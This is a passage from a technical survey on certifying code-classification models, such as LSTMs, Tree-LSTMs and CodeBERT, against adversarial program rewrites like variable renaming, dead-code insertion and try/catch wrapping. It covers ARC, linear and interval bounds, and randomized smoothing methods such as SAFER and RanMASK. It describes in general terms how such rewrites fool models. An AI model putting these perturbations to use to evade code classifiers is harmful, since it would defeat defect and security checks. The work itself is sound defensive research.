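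In 2021, Zhang and colleagues also tested other limits on the model from the second row, which was trained for up to two changes of each kind.

| Limit on each kind of change | Certified | Exhaustive | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7 | 67.3 | 71.2 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 64.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 49.5 | 61.9 | 68.9 |
| 4 | 45.0 | Not measured | 67.9 |
| 5 | 41.7 | Not measured | 67.6 |

With a limit of five, the largest perturbation set had about 10¹⁰ members, too many to enumerate. Exhaustive accuracy can only fall as the set grows, so at this limit it must lie between 41.7% and 61.9%. Certifying the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average. These figures predate the correction, so the certified accuracies are probably somewhat too low.

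Another test is closer to code because its rules match whole phrases. The rules could replace "this is" with "it is", swap "the movie" and "this film", delete "one of" before a superlative, and repeat a question or exclamation mark. Each rule could apply once, along with two synonym substitutions. The ARC-trained LSTM had 74.2% certified accuracy and 77.1% exhaustive accuracy, so rules that span several tokens did not seem to weaken the bounds.

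Counting the changes also helps when the length stays the same. On IMDB reviews with up to two words replaced by synonyms, an ARC-trained model had 71.0% certified accuracy and 86.3% ordinary accuracy. A model trained with the method of Jia and colleagues, which allows for changes to every word, had 64.8% and 76.8%.

But a developer who wants certificates may have to accept a slightly less robust model. On the same IMDB test, ASCC, a method that trains on damaging combinations of synonyms without producing certificates, had an exhaustive accuracy of 80.8%, against 78.2% for ARC. ARC's bounds could not certify any of the ASCC model's predictions.

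### Trees instead of sequences

Programs have a tree structure. Zhang and colleagues extended ARC to Tree-LSTMs, which process a tree from the leaves up. Each word is a leaf with its own state, and each inner node combines the states of its two children. The classifier uses the state at the root.

In a tree, substituting a synonym replaces a leaf, duplicating a word turns one leaf into a pair of identical leaves, and deleting a stop word moves its sibling up to take the parent's place. In "to the movie", with "the movie" grouped together, deleting "the" passes the state of "movie" up unchanged. A whole branch of stop words can disappear if the limit allows it.

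ARC now has to divide the permitted changes between the two children. Let $\mathrm{Tree}(h, g)$ be the state that a node computes from its children's states. Leaving aside deletions that remove a whole child, node $v$ with children $v_1$ and $v_2$ has the states

$$H^{c}_{v} = \bigcup_{c' \le c} \{\mathrm{Tree}(h, g) : h \in H^{c'}_{v_1},\; g \in H^{c-c'}_{v_2}\}.$$

For example, if the node's branch contains one deletion, that deletion is in either the left or right child. With two kinds of change and a limit of two on each, every inner node requires computing 36 combinations. The total computation grows with the size of the tree times the square of $\prod_k \delta_k$.

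The tree experiments used SST, a version of the film-review data with a parse tree for each sentence and five grades of sentiment instead of two. The table has the same format as the one for LSTMs.

| Allowed changes | Normal training | HotFlip training | ARC training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete stop words, use synonyms | 4.1 / 33.8 | 1.6 / 38.4 | 30.9 / 41.9 |
| Duplicate words, use synonyms | 0.0 / 17.9 | 0.0 / 29.0 | 17.1 / 37.6 |
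| Delete stop words, duplicate words | 0.0 / 25.7 | 0.0 / 32.1 | 19.2 / 40.0 |

ARC training made the Tree-LSTMs much more robust. For duplicated words and synonyms, it more than doubled exhaustive accuracy, while ordinary accuracy fell from 50.3% to 46.1%. But the certificates were much weaker than those for sequences. They covered 74% of the sentences that passed the exhaustive check in the first row, but only 45% and 48% in the other two rows.

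The experiments don't show why. With five grades, the correct grade's score has to beat four others instead of one. Combining two intervals at every node may also lose more precision than adding one word to a single interval. Training probably matters too, because Zhang and colleagues gave the worst-case bound a weight of at most 0.10 in the loss for Tree-LSTMs, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for the LSTMs in the earlier table, and so put far less emphasis on tightening the trees' bounds.

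Syntax trees would add further difficulties. A block of code can have twenty statements side by side, while these sentence trees have two children per node. One could group the statements into pairs or process them as a sequence with the original recursion. Many code rewrites also restructure the inner nodes, and each such rewrite would need its own formula. Zhang and colleagues give formulas only for their three changes to words.

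### Which program rewrites would fit

Zhang calls for extending this work to large code models, with the allowed changes written in the same kind of language. Some rewrites would fit the recursion much better than others.

Inserting dead code looks like the best case for ARC. A rule could match `) {`, which usually opens a body of code, and add `if (0) { int <name> = 0; }` after it. ARC counts the whole insertion as one change. Suppose a function has 500 tokens, 20 matching places and 1,000 possible new names. Allowing at most one insertion gives 20,001 possible programs, but ARC needs at most 1,260 interval steps, about as much computation as five ordinary predictions. The new name occurs only once, so the box around the candidate names creates no inconsistent renamings. The intervals would still have to contain the states from all 20 places.

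Wrapping a method in a try/catch block is harder to certify with ARC, because it adds tokens at both ends of the body and an ARC rule matches a fixed number of neighbouring tokens. This rewrite did the most damage to the sequence model that Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked. Two separate rules could open the block without closing it. To prevent this, one could extend the state labels to record whether a block is open and discard any final state where it is. In a syntax tree, the wrapper would be a single new node above the body.

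Renaming fits this approach worst. Each rule's limit applies to individual occurrences, so renaming a variable everywhere requires a limit at least as high as the number of times it occurs. For two variables that each occur fifty times, separate limits of fifty would produce 51² = 2,601 intervals per position.

A better method would replace the counts with a list of the renamed variables. With seven variables and at most two renamings, there are 1 + 7 + 21 = 29 such lists. For each list, the method would put a box around the candidate names at every occurrence of the listed variables and keep all other tokens exact. If the names have the same number of tokens, this takes about as much computation as 58 ordinary predictions and covers all 21 million renamings counted in the second section. In a tree, both children would use the same list, so the method would not have to divide changes between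 them.

This would enforce the limit on renamings but would not ensure that each variable is renamed consistently. The LSTM would receive a new box at each occurrence of a variable, so the variable could still have two names at once. Recording the chosen name as well would prevent this, but with 1,000 candidate names, each pair of variables would need up to a million labels, about as many as there are renamings.

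ARC helps with names of different lengths, because it can use a separate rule for each length. But a developer would have to train an LSTM on the bounds from the start, because ARC certified so little on normally trained LSTMs. Zhang has adapted ARC only to a one-layer transformer, and CodeBERT has twelve layers.

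## Extending the bounds to transformers

CodeBERT and nearly all current code models are transformers, which compare a program's tokens with one another. These comparisons multiply uncertain numbers together, so bounds loosen much faster than in the networks discussed so far. The experiments below use English text or isolated parts of a language model, so their relevance to source code is inferred.

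### What attention does with a renamed variable

A transformer adds an embedding for each token's position to the embedding of the token itself. Each layer then applies attention, followed by a small ordinary network. For attention, the layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token, all of them lists of numbers. The output for token $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

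where $d$ is the length of a query. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. The middle formula, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each layer has several such calculations, called heads, running side by side.

Renaming a variable changes its query, key and value together. For example, a hypothetical attention head might attend to two tokens: a bracket with score 0 and value 0, and a variable with three possible names.

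| Name | Score | Attention weight | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `nbits` | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| `size` | 2 | 0.88 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| `mp3` | −2 | 0.12 | 2.0 | 0.24 |

If the margin is 0.6 minus the output, it is at least 0.1 for every name. Intervals bound the weight and the value separately, so they allow an output of 0.88 × 2.0 = 1.76 and a margin of −1.16. The variable would need both the attention weight of `size` and the value of `mp3` to produce that output.

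### An exact answer for a single head

For one head and a list of permitted tokens, the exact worst case is easy to compute, as Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, points out. The output can reach a number $\lambda$ only if some choice of tokens makes

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(v_j - \lambda) \ge 0.$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, the bracket contributes −0.6. The variable contributes 0.40 as `nbits`, −2.96 as `size` and 0.19 as `mp3`. The highest total is −0.2, so no name gives an output as high as 0.6. Each token has its own term in the sum, so we can pick the worst substitute for each token separately. Repeating the test with other values of $\lambda$ finds the exact maximum output. If the token that supplies the query can also change, we repeat the calculation for each of its substitutes.

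Ataei's test lets each token change independently. It should also work for renaming if the query is fixed and all names have the same number of tokens. The test would then add up the terms for all occurrences of a variable before choosing its name, as the interval method does for an affine first layer.

This works only in the first layer. The inputs to later layers already mix information from many tokens, so their possible values no longer form a short list. Ataei proves that if we enclose these values in boxes instead, finding the worst case is NP-hard for one head and two tokens, provided the query and a key can both vary. The difficulty comes from multiplying the query by the key, and softmax adds none. If the score between the two tokens can move by somewhere between 1.12 and 2, no efficient method can always estimate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP.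 Any fast method that uses boxes must therefore give loose bounds on some inputs.

### Linear bounds through three layers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier for transformers by extending CROWN's linear bounds to attention. To bound a product $xy$, they use the known ranges $[l_x, u_x]$ and $[l_y, u_y]$. Since $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ and $(x - l_x)(u_y - y)$ cannot be negative, multiplying out gives

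$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

For softmax, the method draws lines above and below each exponential, adds these up, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and applies the product rule again. The line below each exponential has to stay positive, because otherwise the lower bound on the sum could reach zero and the reciprocal would have no upper bound.

The product rule is weak when the query and the key come from the same variable. Suppose both equal $x$, which lies in [−1, 1]. Their product $x^2$ is never negative, but the rule's lower bound is $-2x - 1$, which falls to −3. Plain interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1.

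Attention also greatly increases the computation needed to work backwards from the margin, because every output depends on every position. Shi and colleagues therefore work forwards through the attention steps, writing the bounds as functions of only the embeddings that can change, and backwards through everything else. On a small model trained on Yelp reviews, this took 26 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for a fully backward calculation, and the certified radius was almost the same (0.946 against 0.947).

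Their main experiments used sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, four heads per layer and 256 numbers per token. They let the embedding of one word move anywhere within a ball and looked for the largest radius they could certify. For comparison, they tried replacing the word with every other word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the prediction. The table gives averages for ten Yelp sentences of at most 32 tokens.

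| Layers | Radius certified with intervals | Radius certified with linear bounds | Distance to nearest harmful word | Linear bounds as share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

Each added layer shrank the radius certified by interval bounds by a factor of hundreds or more. Linear bounds did far better but still lost most of their certified radius by the third layer. On SST, a dataset of film-review sentences, the share fell more slowly, from 69% to 29%.

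These radii give little information about robustness to renaming. A ball covers a new name only if the name's embedding lies inside it, and a ball that reaches 7% of the way to the nearest harmful word may contain no other word. Renaming a variable also changes every occurrence of it. Shi and colleagues certified changes at two positions, on sentences of at most 16 tokens, and the average radius for the three-layer Yelp model was 0.035.

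### Why layer normalization is a problem

Transformers repeatedly apply layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If a number's distance from the mean could be positive or negative, the linear lower bound on its square is zero. When this happens to many of the numbers, the lower bound on the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it gives a huge range of possible outputs.

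Shi and colleagues removed the division from their models, but also tested the standard version. The embeddings were much farther apart in the standard version, so dividing the radius by the distance to the nearest harmful word gives a fairer comparison than the radius alone. For a one-layer Yelp model, that share was 48% without the division and 0.13% with it. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed (91.5% against 91.7%).

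A developer training a new code model could make the same change with little apparent downside. But CodeBERT was pretrained with the division, and removing it afterwards would change what the network computes.

### Zonotopes and adjustable planes

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, used zonotopes in place of linear bounds. The symbols in an ordinary zonotope vary independently, which suits box-shaped input regions. Their tool, DeepT, accommodates ball-shaped regions by adding symbols with a joint limit, for example on the sum of their squares. They report certified radii averaging 28 times those of the best earlier method.

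DeepT was also the first tool to certify transformers on long sequences in which each word could be replaced with any of its synonyms. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on sequences where checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as certification. Replacing words with synonyms is closer to renaming than perturbing them within a ball is, though synonyms are probably still easier to certify. According to DeepT's documentation, the faster experiments need a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, and the full set needs 24 GB.

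Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, dispute the claim of better results, writing that DeepT is faster than the backward method of Shi and colleagues but does not certify more. The two groups may mean different versions of that method, since DeepT's experiments include the combined forward and backward version.

Huang, Wei and colleagues kept linear bounds and made the product rule adjustable. A product has two equally good lower planes, one for each of two opposite corners of the range, and any weighted average of them is also a valid lower bound. For the variable multiplied by itself, the planes are $-2x - 1$ and $2x - 1$. Each falls to −3 somewhere in [−1, 1], but their average is −1 everywhere. The true minimum is 0, so averaging reduces the error from 3 to 1. The verifier searches for the weights that give the best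 final margin.

The gain was modest. On three-layer Yelp models, the average radius rose from 0.130 to 0.142, while the time to check one radius rose from at most 21 seconds to at most 100. Finding the largest certifiable radius took about 15 such checks. Huang, Wei and colleagues stopped at three layers, citing the limits of current techniques and of their hardware. They also left out tests with more than three changed positions because the radii would become too small to compare. Renaming a variable can change more positions than that, since it changes every occurrence, and the variable `s` in `av_fft_init` occurs six times.

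Ataei's own bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN on the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model. They are tighter because they account for how attention weights and values change together. But Ataei tested each head separately, with changes applied directly to that head's input. A certificate for the whole model would also have to carry the uncertainty from each layer to the next.

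### When one new name adds several tokens

All of these verifiers assume that the number of tokens stays the same. Renaming can break this assumption because CodeBERT splits some names into more pieces (subwords) than others. Suppose `inverse` is one subword and `CPUArchState` is three (`CPU`, `Arch` and `State`). The parameter `inverse` occurs twice in `av_fft_init`, so renaming it to `CPUArchState` adds four tokens. The tokens between the two occurrences move two places to the right, and those after the second move four.

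The network adds a position embedding to every token, so the renaming changes the input even for tokens that keep their text. The renaming can also push the end of a long function past CodeBERT's limit of 512 tokens, so the model never processes the last few tokens. A certificate has to cover these effects too.

One solution is to group the names by length. If candidate names have between one and four pieces, a single renamed variable gives four possible lengths and two renamed variables give 16 combinations. For seven variables and at most two renamings, there are

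$$1 + 7 \times 4 + 21 \times 16 = 365$$

cases. Within each case every token has a fixed position, so a box can cover all names of the right length. With intervals, this would take about as much computation as 730 ordinary predictions. If all seven variables could change, there would be more than 16,000 cases, even without counting those in which some variables keep their names. A developer could avoid the problem by training a model that treats every identifier as one token, but that model could not share what it learns about `State` between `CPUArchState` and other names.

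### ARC for one-way attention

ARC relies on the LSTM's current state to summarise the beginning of a program, but CodeBERT has no such state. Its attention works in both directions, so changing the last line of a function can alter the first token's vector in later layers. With CodeBERT, ARC therefore cannot process a shared beginning once and reuse the result.

Many models that generate text or code are decoder-only transformers, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) introduced ARC-Tran, which extends ARC to a one-layer model of this kind.

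They first had to separate tokens from positions. If $t_j$ is the embedding of input token $j$ and $p_i$ is the embedding of position $i$, a token that moves from place $j$ to place $i$ gets

$$e_{i,j} = t_j + p_i.$$

For example, deleting "to" from "to the" moves "the" to the first position, so its embedding becomes $t_2 + p_1$ instead of $t_2 + p_2$. ARC already records both $i$ and $j$ for every set of states, so it can always use the right sum.

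The other obstacle is that the last token attends to all earlier ones. Storing an interval for every earlier key and value would take more memory and wouldn't preserve the limits on how many changes are allowed. If only one word of "A B" may change to a synonym, the intervals still cover the version in which both have changed.

Zhang and colleagues instead compute attention as a running average. Let $s_i$ be the score of token $i$ for the last token's query, and let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. Starting from $g_1 = s_1$ and $f_1 = v_1$, the network updates

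$$g_i = \ln\!\big(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}\big), \qquad f_i = v_i\,\sigma(s_i - g_{i-1}) + f_{i-1}\,\sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i).$$

Here $g_i$ is the logarithm of the total weight so far, and $f_i$ is the weighted average of the values so far. Suppose three tokens have unnormalised weights 1, 1 and 2 and values 4, 0 and 1. The average is 4 after the first token, 2 after the second and 1.5 after the third. The usual formula gives the same final result, (4 + 0 + 2)/4. Each step depends only on the one before, as ARC requires.

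The method needs the last token's query, or bounds on it, from the start. This requirement should be easier to meet for code than for English, because a function usually ends with a closing bracket, which renaming can move but not replace.

Intervals still lose precision in the update because they ignore that the two values of $\sigma$ always add up to 1. If $v_i$ and $f_{i-1}$ are both exactly 5 and the new token's share is between 0.2 and 0.8, the average must be 5, but bounding the terms separately gives [2, 8]. Zhang and colleagues rewrite the update as $(v_i - f_{i-1})\,\sigma(s_i - g_{i-1}) + f_{i-1}$, which gives exactly 5 here. They also compute a second version with the roles of $v_i$ and $f_{i-1}$ exchanged, and intersect the two intervals.

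ARC-Tran was tested on SST2 with up to two duplicated words and two synonym substitutions. The transformer had one layer, two heads and no layer normalization. The figures are percentages of the test set.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.9 | 9.1 | 63.3 |
| Random variants | 80.5 | 9.0 | 67.3 |
| HotFlip | 79.8 | 14.2 | 71.2 |
| ARC-Tran | 79.2 | 64.8 | 72.7 |

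Compared with HotFlip training, ARC-Tran made the model only slightly more robust, but it raised certified accuracy by about 50 points. The ARC-Tran model also had higher certified and exhaustive accuracy than the ARC-trained LSTM, which scored 58.7% and 64.0%. Most of the transformer's advantage seems to come from the network itself, since with normal training the transformer's exhaustive accuracy was 63.3% and the LSTM's was 55.1%.

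Extending ARC-Tran to more layers would be difficult. The running average works because only the last token's query matters. In a two-layer model, the second layer also needs the first layer's output for every earlier token, and each of those tokens has its own query. The method would need a running average for every position, so its state would grow with the length of the program. Computing attention one token at a time is also much slower on a GPU than the usual matrix multiplication.

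### The distance to CodeBERT

Nobody seems to have reported a deterministic certificate for a transformer of CodeBERT's size against changes to its input tokens. ARC-Tran's certificates cover a one-layer network. Bonaert and colleagues' synonym certificates may cover a deeper one, since DeepT's documentation includes a six-layer example. However, that example uses a ball around the embeddings instead of word substitutions.

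| | Shi and colleagues | ARC-Tran | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Up to 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Heads per layer | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Layer normalization | Without division | None | Standard |
| Direction of attention | Both | Backwards only | Both |
| Changes covered by certificates | Ball around one or two embeddings | Duplicated words and synonyms | None of this kind |

Excluding embeddings, the largest model of Shi and colleagues has about 1.6 million weights, while CodeBERT has about 85 million. Each attention head must also compare 262,144 pairs of tokens for a 512-token function, versus 1,024 for a 32-token sentence.

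Current models that write code are even harder to certify because they have billions of weights and often dozens of layers. Many of them use one-way attention, which suits ARC better than CodeBERT's design does, but ARC-Tran's running average still works for only one layer. Outsiders cannot compute these bounds for many of the strongest models, because the calculation requires the weights, which the developers keep secret.

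## Certifying by majority vote over randomly hidden names

Randomized smoothing makes many random variants of an input, classifies each one with an ordinary classifier (the base model), and outputs the class with the most votes. It uses only the base model's predictions, not its weights, so it works with a model of any size. The certificate covers the result of the vote, not the base model's answer to the original program, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to use the vote for every prediction.

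Researchers developed these methods on images and English text. The figures for program names below are calculations, not measurements.

### Why a wide margin protects the vote

Suppose 90% of all possible variants of a program get the label "defective", and no allowed change can affect more than 30% of the variants. After any such change, at least 60% will still get that label. That is a majority, so the prediction cannot change. If the share had been 75%, it could fall to 45%, and there would be no certificate.

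For this to work, the random changes must be large compared with the adversary's. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter added random noise to every pixel of an image. If the noise is much larger than the adversary's change, almost any noisy copy of the altered image could just as well have come from the original, so the votes on the two images must be similar. The proof assumes nothing about the base model. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method reached a certified accuracy of 49% against small changes. No other certification method had worked on that dataset at the time.

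One cannot add a small amount of noise to a word or a name, so methods for text replace words at random or hide them.

### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes random variants of a text by replacing every word with a random member of that word's sampling set, which holds up to 100 similar words. If an adversary swaps a word for a synonym, *SAFER* draws that word's replacement from the synonym's set instead. The vote changes little if the two sets share most of their words.

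Let $q_j$ be the fraction of the sampling set that the $j$-th changed word shares with its synonym's set. If the adversary changes $R$ words, the vote share of any class moves by at most

$$1 - q_1 q_2 \cdots q_R.$$

To cover every possible attack, the calculation uses the synonym with the smallest overlap for each word, then the $R$ words with the smallest of these overlaps. Those $R$ overlaps limit how much any class's vote share can change. The leading class could lose that much while another class gains as much, so its lead must be more than twice the limit. With ten changed words and an overlap of 98% for each, vote shares change by at most 0.183, so a lead of 0.37 is enough.

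Ye and colleagues let the adversary change every word in a review, which is possible because different words often have the same sampling set. If a chain of synonyms connects fewer than 100 words, all of those words share one sampling set, and swapping one for another does not affect the vote. They also prove that no better bound can be derived from the vote shares alone, because for some base model with the same shares, the vote share would fall by the full amount the bound allows.

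On IMDB film reviews, a convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 81.2% with SAFER and 79.7% with the interval method of Jia and colleagues. On Amazon reviews, which have five classes, the figures were 24.9% and 14.0%. SAFER also worked with BERT, a large pretrained transformer that interval methods could not handle, and with BERT its certified accuracy on IMDB rose to 87.4%. Without a defense, BERT classified only 20.1% of the reviews correctly under attack.

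Larger sampling sets lower accuracy but increase the share of correct predictions that have a certificate. With 20 words per set, the convolutional network classified 88.5% of the reviews correctly, and 65.6% both correctly and with a certificate. With 1,000 words, the two figures were 67.5% and 65.1%, so almost every correct prediction had a certificate.

For programs, one could draw a different random name for each variable from the same sampling set. The original names would then have no effect on the vote, so the prediction would be fully robust to renaming. But the base model could not learn anything from the original names.

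### Hiding all but k names

Hiding names at random is a compromise between using all of them and using none. Levine and Feizi (2019) introduced the method for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, where they hid most of the pixels, and the same proof works for names.

Suppose a program $x$ has $h$ identifiers. The method keeps $k$ of them, chosen at random, and replaces every occurrence of the others with placeholders. There are $\binom{h}{k}$ possible copies, and $p_c(x)$ is the share of them that the base model assigns to class $c$.

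Now suppose an adversary renames $r$ identifiers, which gives the program $x'$. Make a hidden copy of each program by keeping the same $k$ identifiers. If the adversary renamed none of those $k$, the two copies are identical, because placeholders cover every difference. The base model then gives both copies the same label. This happens for $\binom{h-r}{k}$ of the $\binom{h}{k}$ choices. For all other choices, the proof assumes the worst, which is that every vote changes. Therefore

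$$|p_c(x') - p_c(x)| \;\le\; \Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{h-r}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}.$$

If $p_c(x) > \tfrac12 + \Delta$, class $c$ keeps more than half of the votes, and the prediction cannot change. With many classes, a lead of more than $2\Delta$ over every other class is also enough. For example, a class with 48% of the votes would be safe against $\Delta = 0.15$ if no other class had more than 10%.

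This certificate holds for any new names, so it does not need a list of candidates. It also avoids two problems that weakened the interval bounds. Inconsistent renamings never arise because all occurrences of a variable are hidden or left visible together, and a long new name cannot shift the other tokens when a placeholder replaces it.

The proof requires that a hidden copy contain no trace of the hidden names. For example, placeholders must not be made to match the length of the names they replace. Numbering the placeholders by order of first appearance is safe and lets the base model distinguish the variables. The random choice of which names to keep must not depend on the names either.

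Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. Keeping 45 pixels gave an accuracy of about 97%, and at least half of the test images had a certificate against any change to eight pixels. Keeping only five pixels reduced accuracy to about 32%. Another group's method from about the same time, which used random noise instead of hiding pixels, certified at least half of the images against changes to at most four pixels. Hiding works better partly because the base model's input shows which pixels are missing. Levine and Feizi encoded a hidden pixel differently from every shade of grey, including black.

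### Seven names

The table applies the formula to a function with seven identifiers. The certified radius is the largest number of renamed identifiers that a certificate can cover if every copy with hidden names gets the same label.

| Names kept (k) | Possible hidden copies | Δ for 1 renaming | Δ for 2 | Δ for 3 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 3 |
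| 2 | 21 | 0.286 | 0.524 | 0.714 | 1 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.429 | 0.714 | 0.886 | 1 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.571 | 0.857 | 0.971 | 0 |

With $k = 1$, each hidden copy shows one name, so $\Delta = r/7$. Renaming three identifiers can change three of the seven votes, which leaves a majority of four, but renaming a fourth could reverse the result. With $k = 2$, renaming one identifier affects six of the 21 copies, and renaming two affects 11, which is more than half.

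No certificate can cover half of the names, whatever the choice of $k \ge 1$. $\Delta$ equals $r/h$ when $k = 1$ and increases with $k$, so it is at least $r/h$. A vote share cannot exceed 1, so a certificate requires $\Delta < \tfrac12$ and therefore $r < h/2$. The limit falls to at most 29% of the names for $k = 2$, 21% for $k = 3$ and 13% for $k = 5$.

This is a serious restriction for small functions. Only three identifiers in `av_fft_init` can be renamed without changing other code. With $k = 1$, a certificate can cover only one renaming, but the change that fooled CodeBERT renamed two parameters.

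Hiding all the names ($k = 0$) removes the limit, because every renaming of a program then gives the same hidden copy. A single prediction is enough, and it is fully robust to renaming, but the model loses whatever accuracy the names contributed. A developer should therefore measure accuracy with $k = 0$ first. If keeping one or two names does not clearly improve accuracy, random hiding weakens the guarantee and adds computation for no benefit.

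A prediction with a small certified radius may still be robust to more renamings. A base model that ignores names would vote unanimously and be robust to renaming all seven, but with $k = 1$ the certificate would still stop at three. The formula uses only the vote share, so it gives the same radius to a model that also votes unanimously but relies on whichever name it can see.

### RanMASK's results on text

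SAFER assumes that the adversary uses the defender's list of synonyms. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, point out that real attacks use other lists, generate substitutes with a language model, or misspell words. Their method, RanMASK, adapts Levine and Feizi's method to text, so it covers any replacement of a limited number of words.

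BERT-like models suit this method well because they are pretrained to fill in hidden words. Zeng and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on texts with hidden words. They report certifying more than half of the articles in AG News against changes to any five words, and more than half of the film-review sentences in SST2 against changes to any two.

These figures are probably one word too high, because the published procedure tests one changed word, then two, and so on, and returns the first number that fails instead of the last that passes. The AG News results fit this mistake. The last column of the table gives the largest number that the formula allows for an article of average length (43 words), even with a unanimous vote.

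| Words hidden | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Reported median number of words | Largest number possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 6 |
| 95% | 85.8 | 5 | 12 |

When 40% of the words are hidden, each word is visible in 60% of the copies, so changing it could alter 60% of the votes and no certificate is possible. Subtracting one from every reported median removes the contradiction and leaves four words for AG News and one for SST2. *MaskPure* (2024) follows a similar procedure and seems to have the same problem, since it reports a median of one word with only 10% of the words hidden.

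How many words can be hidden without losing much accuracy depends on the task. With 90% hidden, RanMASK still classified 91.1% of the news articles correctly, but only 49.6% of the film-review sentences, about the same as guessing. Zeng and colleagues explain that an article contains many words related to its topic, while a sentence's sentiment can depend on a single word. Code may tolerate hidden names better than English tolerates hidden words, because operators, calls and control flow remain visible.

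Later work applies the same idea elsewhere. *CluCERT* (2025) combines hidden words and synonyms in a vote over a large language model's answers, and *RobustMask* (2025) uses random hiding to protect models that rank texts. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), Delattre, Wu and colleagues certify safety filters against simultaneous changes to text and images. Han and colleagues applied a similar formula to identifiers in code, using 100 votes per program.

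### RanMASK's sharper factor

The formula for $\Delta$ assumes that every copy showing a changed word originally voted for the leading class. Some of those copies may have voted for another class, and the leading class cannot lose votes it never had. Zeng and colleagues therefore multiply $\Delta$ by a factor $\beta$:

$$p_c(x) - p_c(x') \le \beta\Delta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the probability that the model classifies a copy of the original text with randomly hidden words as $c$, given that at least one of the words the adversary will change is visible in that copy. The inequality is correct, but $\beta$ is difficult to work with because it depends on which words the adversary chooses.

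To estimate $\beta$, Zeng and colleagues drew 200 random sets of words for each text. For each set, they made 10,000 copies of the text with words hidden at random, discarded those that showed none of the chosen words, and measured the share of votes for $c$ among the rest. The average over the 200 sets was very close to the overall vote share, so they used the vote share as $\beta$ in all their experiments.

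But an adversary does not choose words at random. Suppose a function has seven names, $k = 2$, and 16 of the 21 hidden copies vote "defective". Renaming one identifier affects six copies. The plain formula leaves only 10 certain votes out of 21, so it gives no certificate. With $\beta = 16/21$, the result is

$$\frac{16}{21} - \frac{16}{21} \times \frac{6}{21} \approx 0.544,$$

so RanMASK's test would certify the prediction.

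Whether that is justified depends on which copies voted "defective". If all six copies that show the variable `len` voted "defective", the true $\beta$ for `len` is 1. Renaming `len` could then reverse all six votes and leave 10, which is a minority, so the certificate would be false. If instead each of the seven names is shown in at least one copy that voted against "defective", then each name appears in at most five of the 16 copies that voted "defective". At least 11 votes would survive any single renaming, so the certificate would be correct, although the plain formula could not have produced it.

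A sound version of the method would use the largest $\beta$ over all the sets of names an adversary could change. For a function with few names, one can classify every copy with hidden names and count the votes at risk for each set. Long texts have too many sets to check, so $\beta = 1$ is the safe choice.

### From sampled votes to a bound

With seven names and $k = 1$, seven predictions give the exact vote share. With 40 names and $k = 5$, there are 658,008 hidden copies, so one has to estimate the share from a random sample and allow for sampling error, which makes the certificate probabilistic.

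Suppose 100 random copies all vote for the same class. If the class's true share of all copies were $p$, the probability of this result would be $p^{100}$. For $p = 0.933$, that is about 0.001. So if the user accepts an error probability of $\alpha = 0.001$, the lower bound on the true share is 0.933. In general, $n$ unanimous votes give the bound

$$\alpha^{1/n}.$$

If some copies vote for other classes, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound follows from the same reasoning. It is the true share at which the chance of getting at least as many votes as were observed is exactly $\alpha$. The bound is 0.911 for 99 votes out of 100 and about 0.84 for 95.

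The certificate requires this lower bound, not the observed share, to exceed $\tfrac12 + \Delta$. For seven names, $k = 1$ and three renamings, the threshold is 0.929. A hundred unanimous votes narrowly pass, but one dissenting vote among the hundred reduces the certified radius to two. Fewer than 94 votes cannot pass even if unanimous.

Ye and colleagues used a simpler but looser bound, Hoeffding's inequality. With 5,000 variants, two classes and an error level of 1%, it adds about 0.046 to the lead that the top class needs.

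### Practical choices

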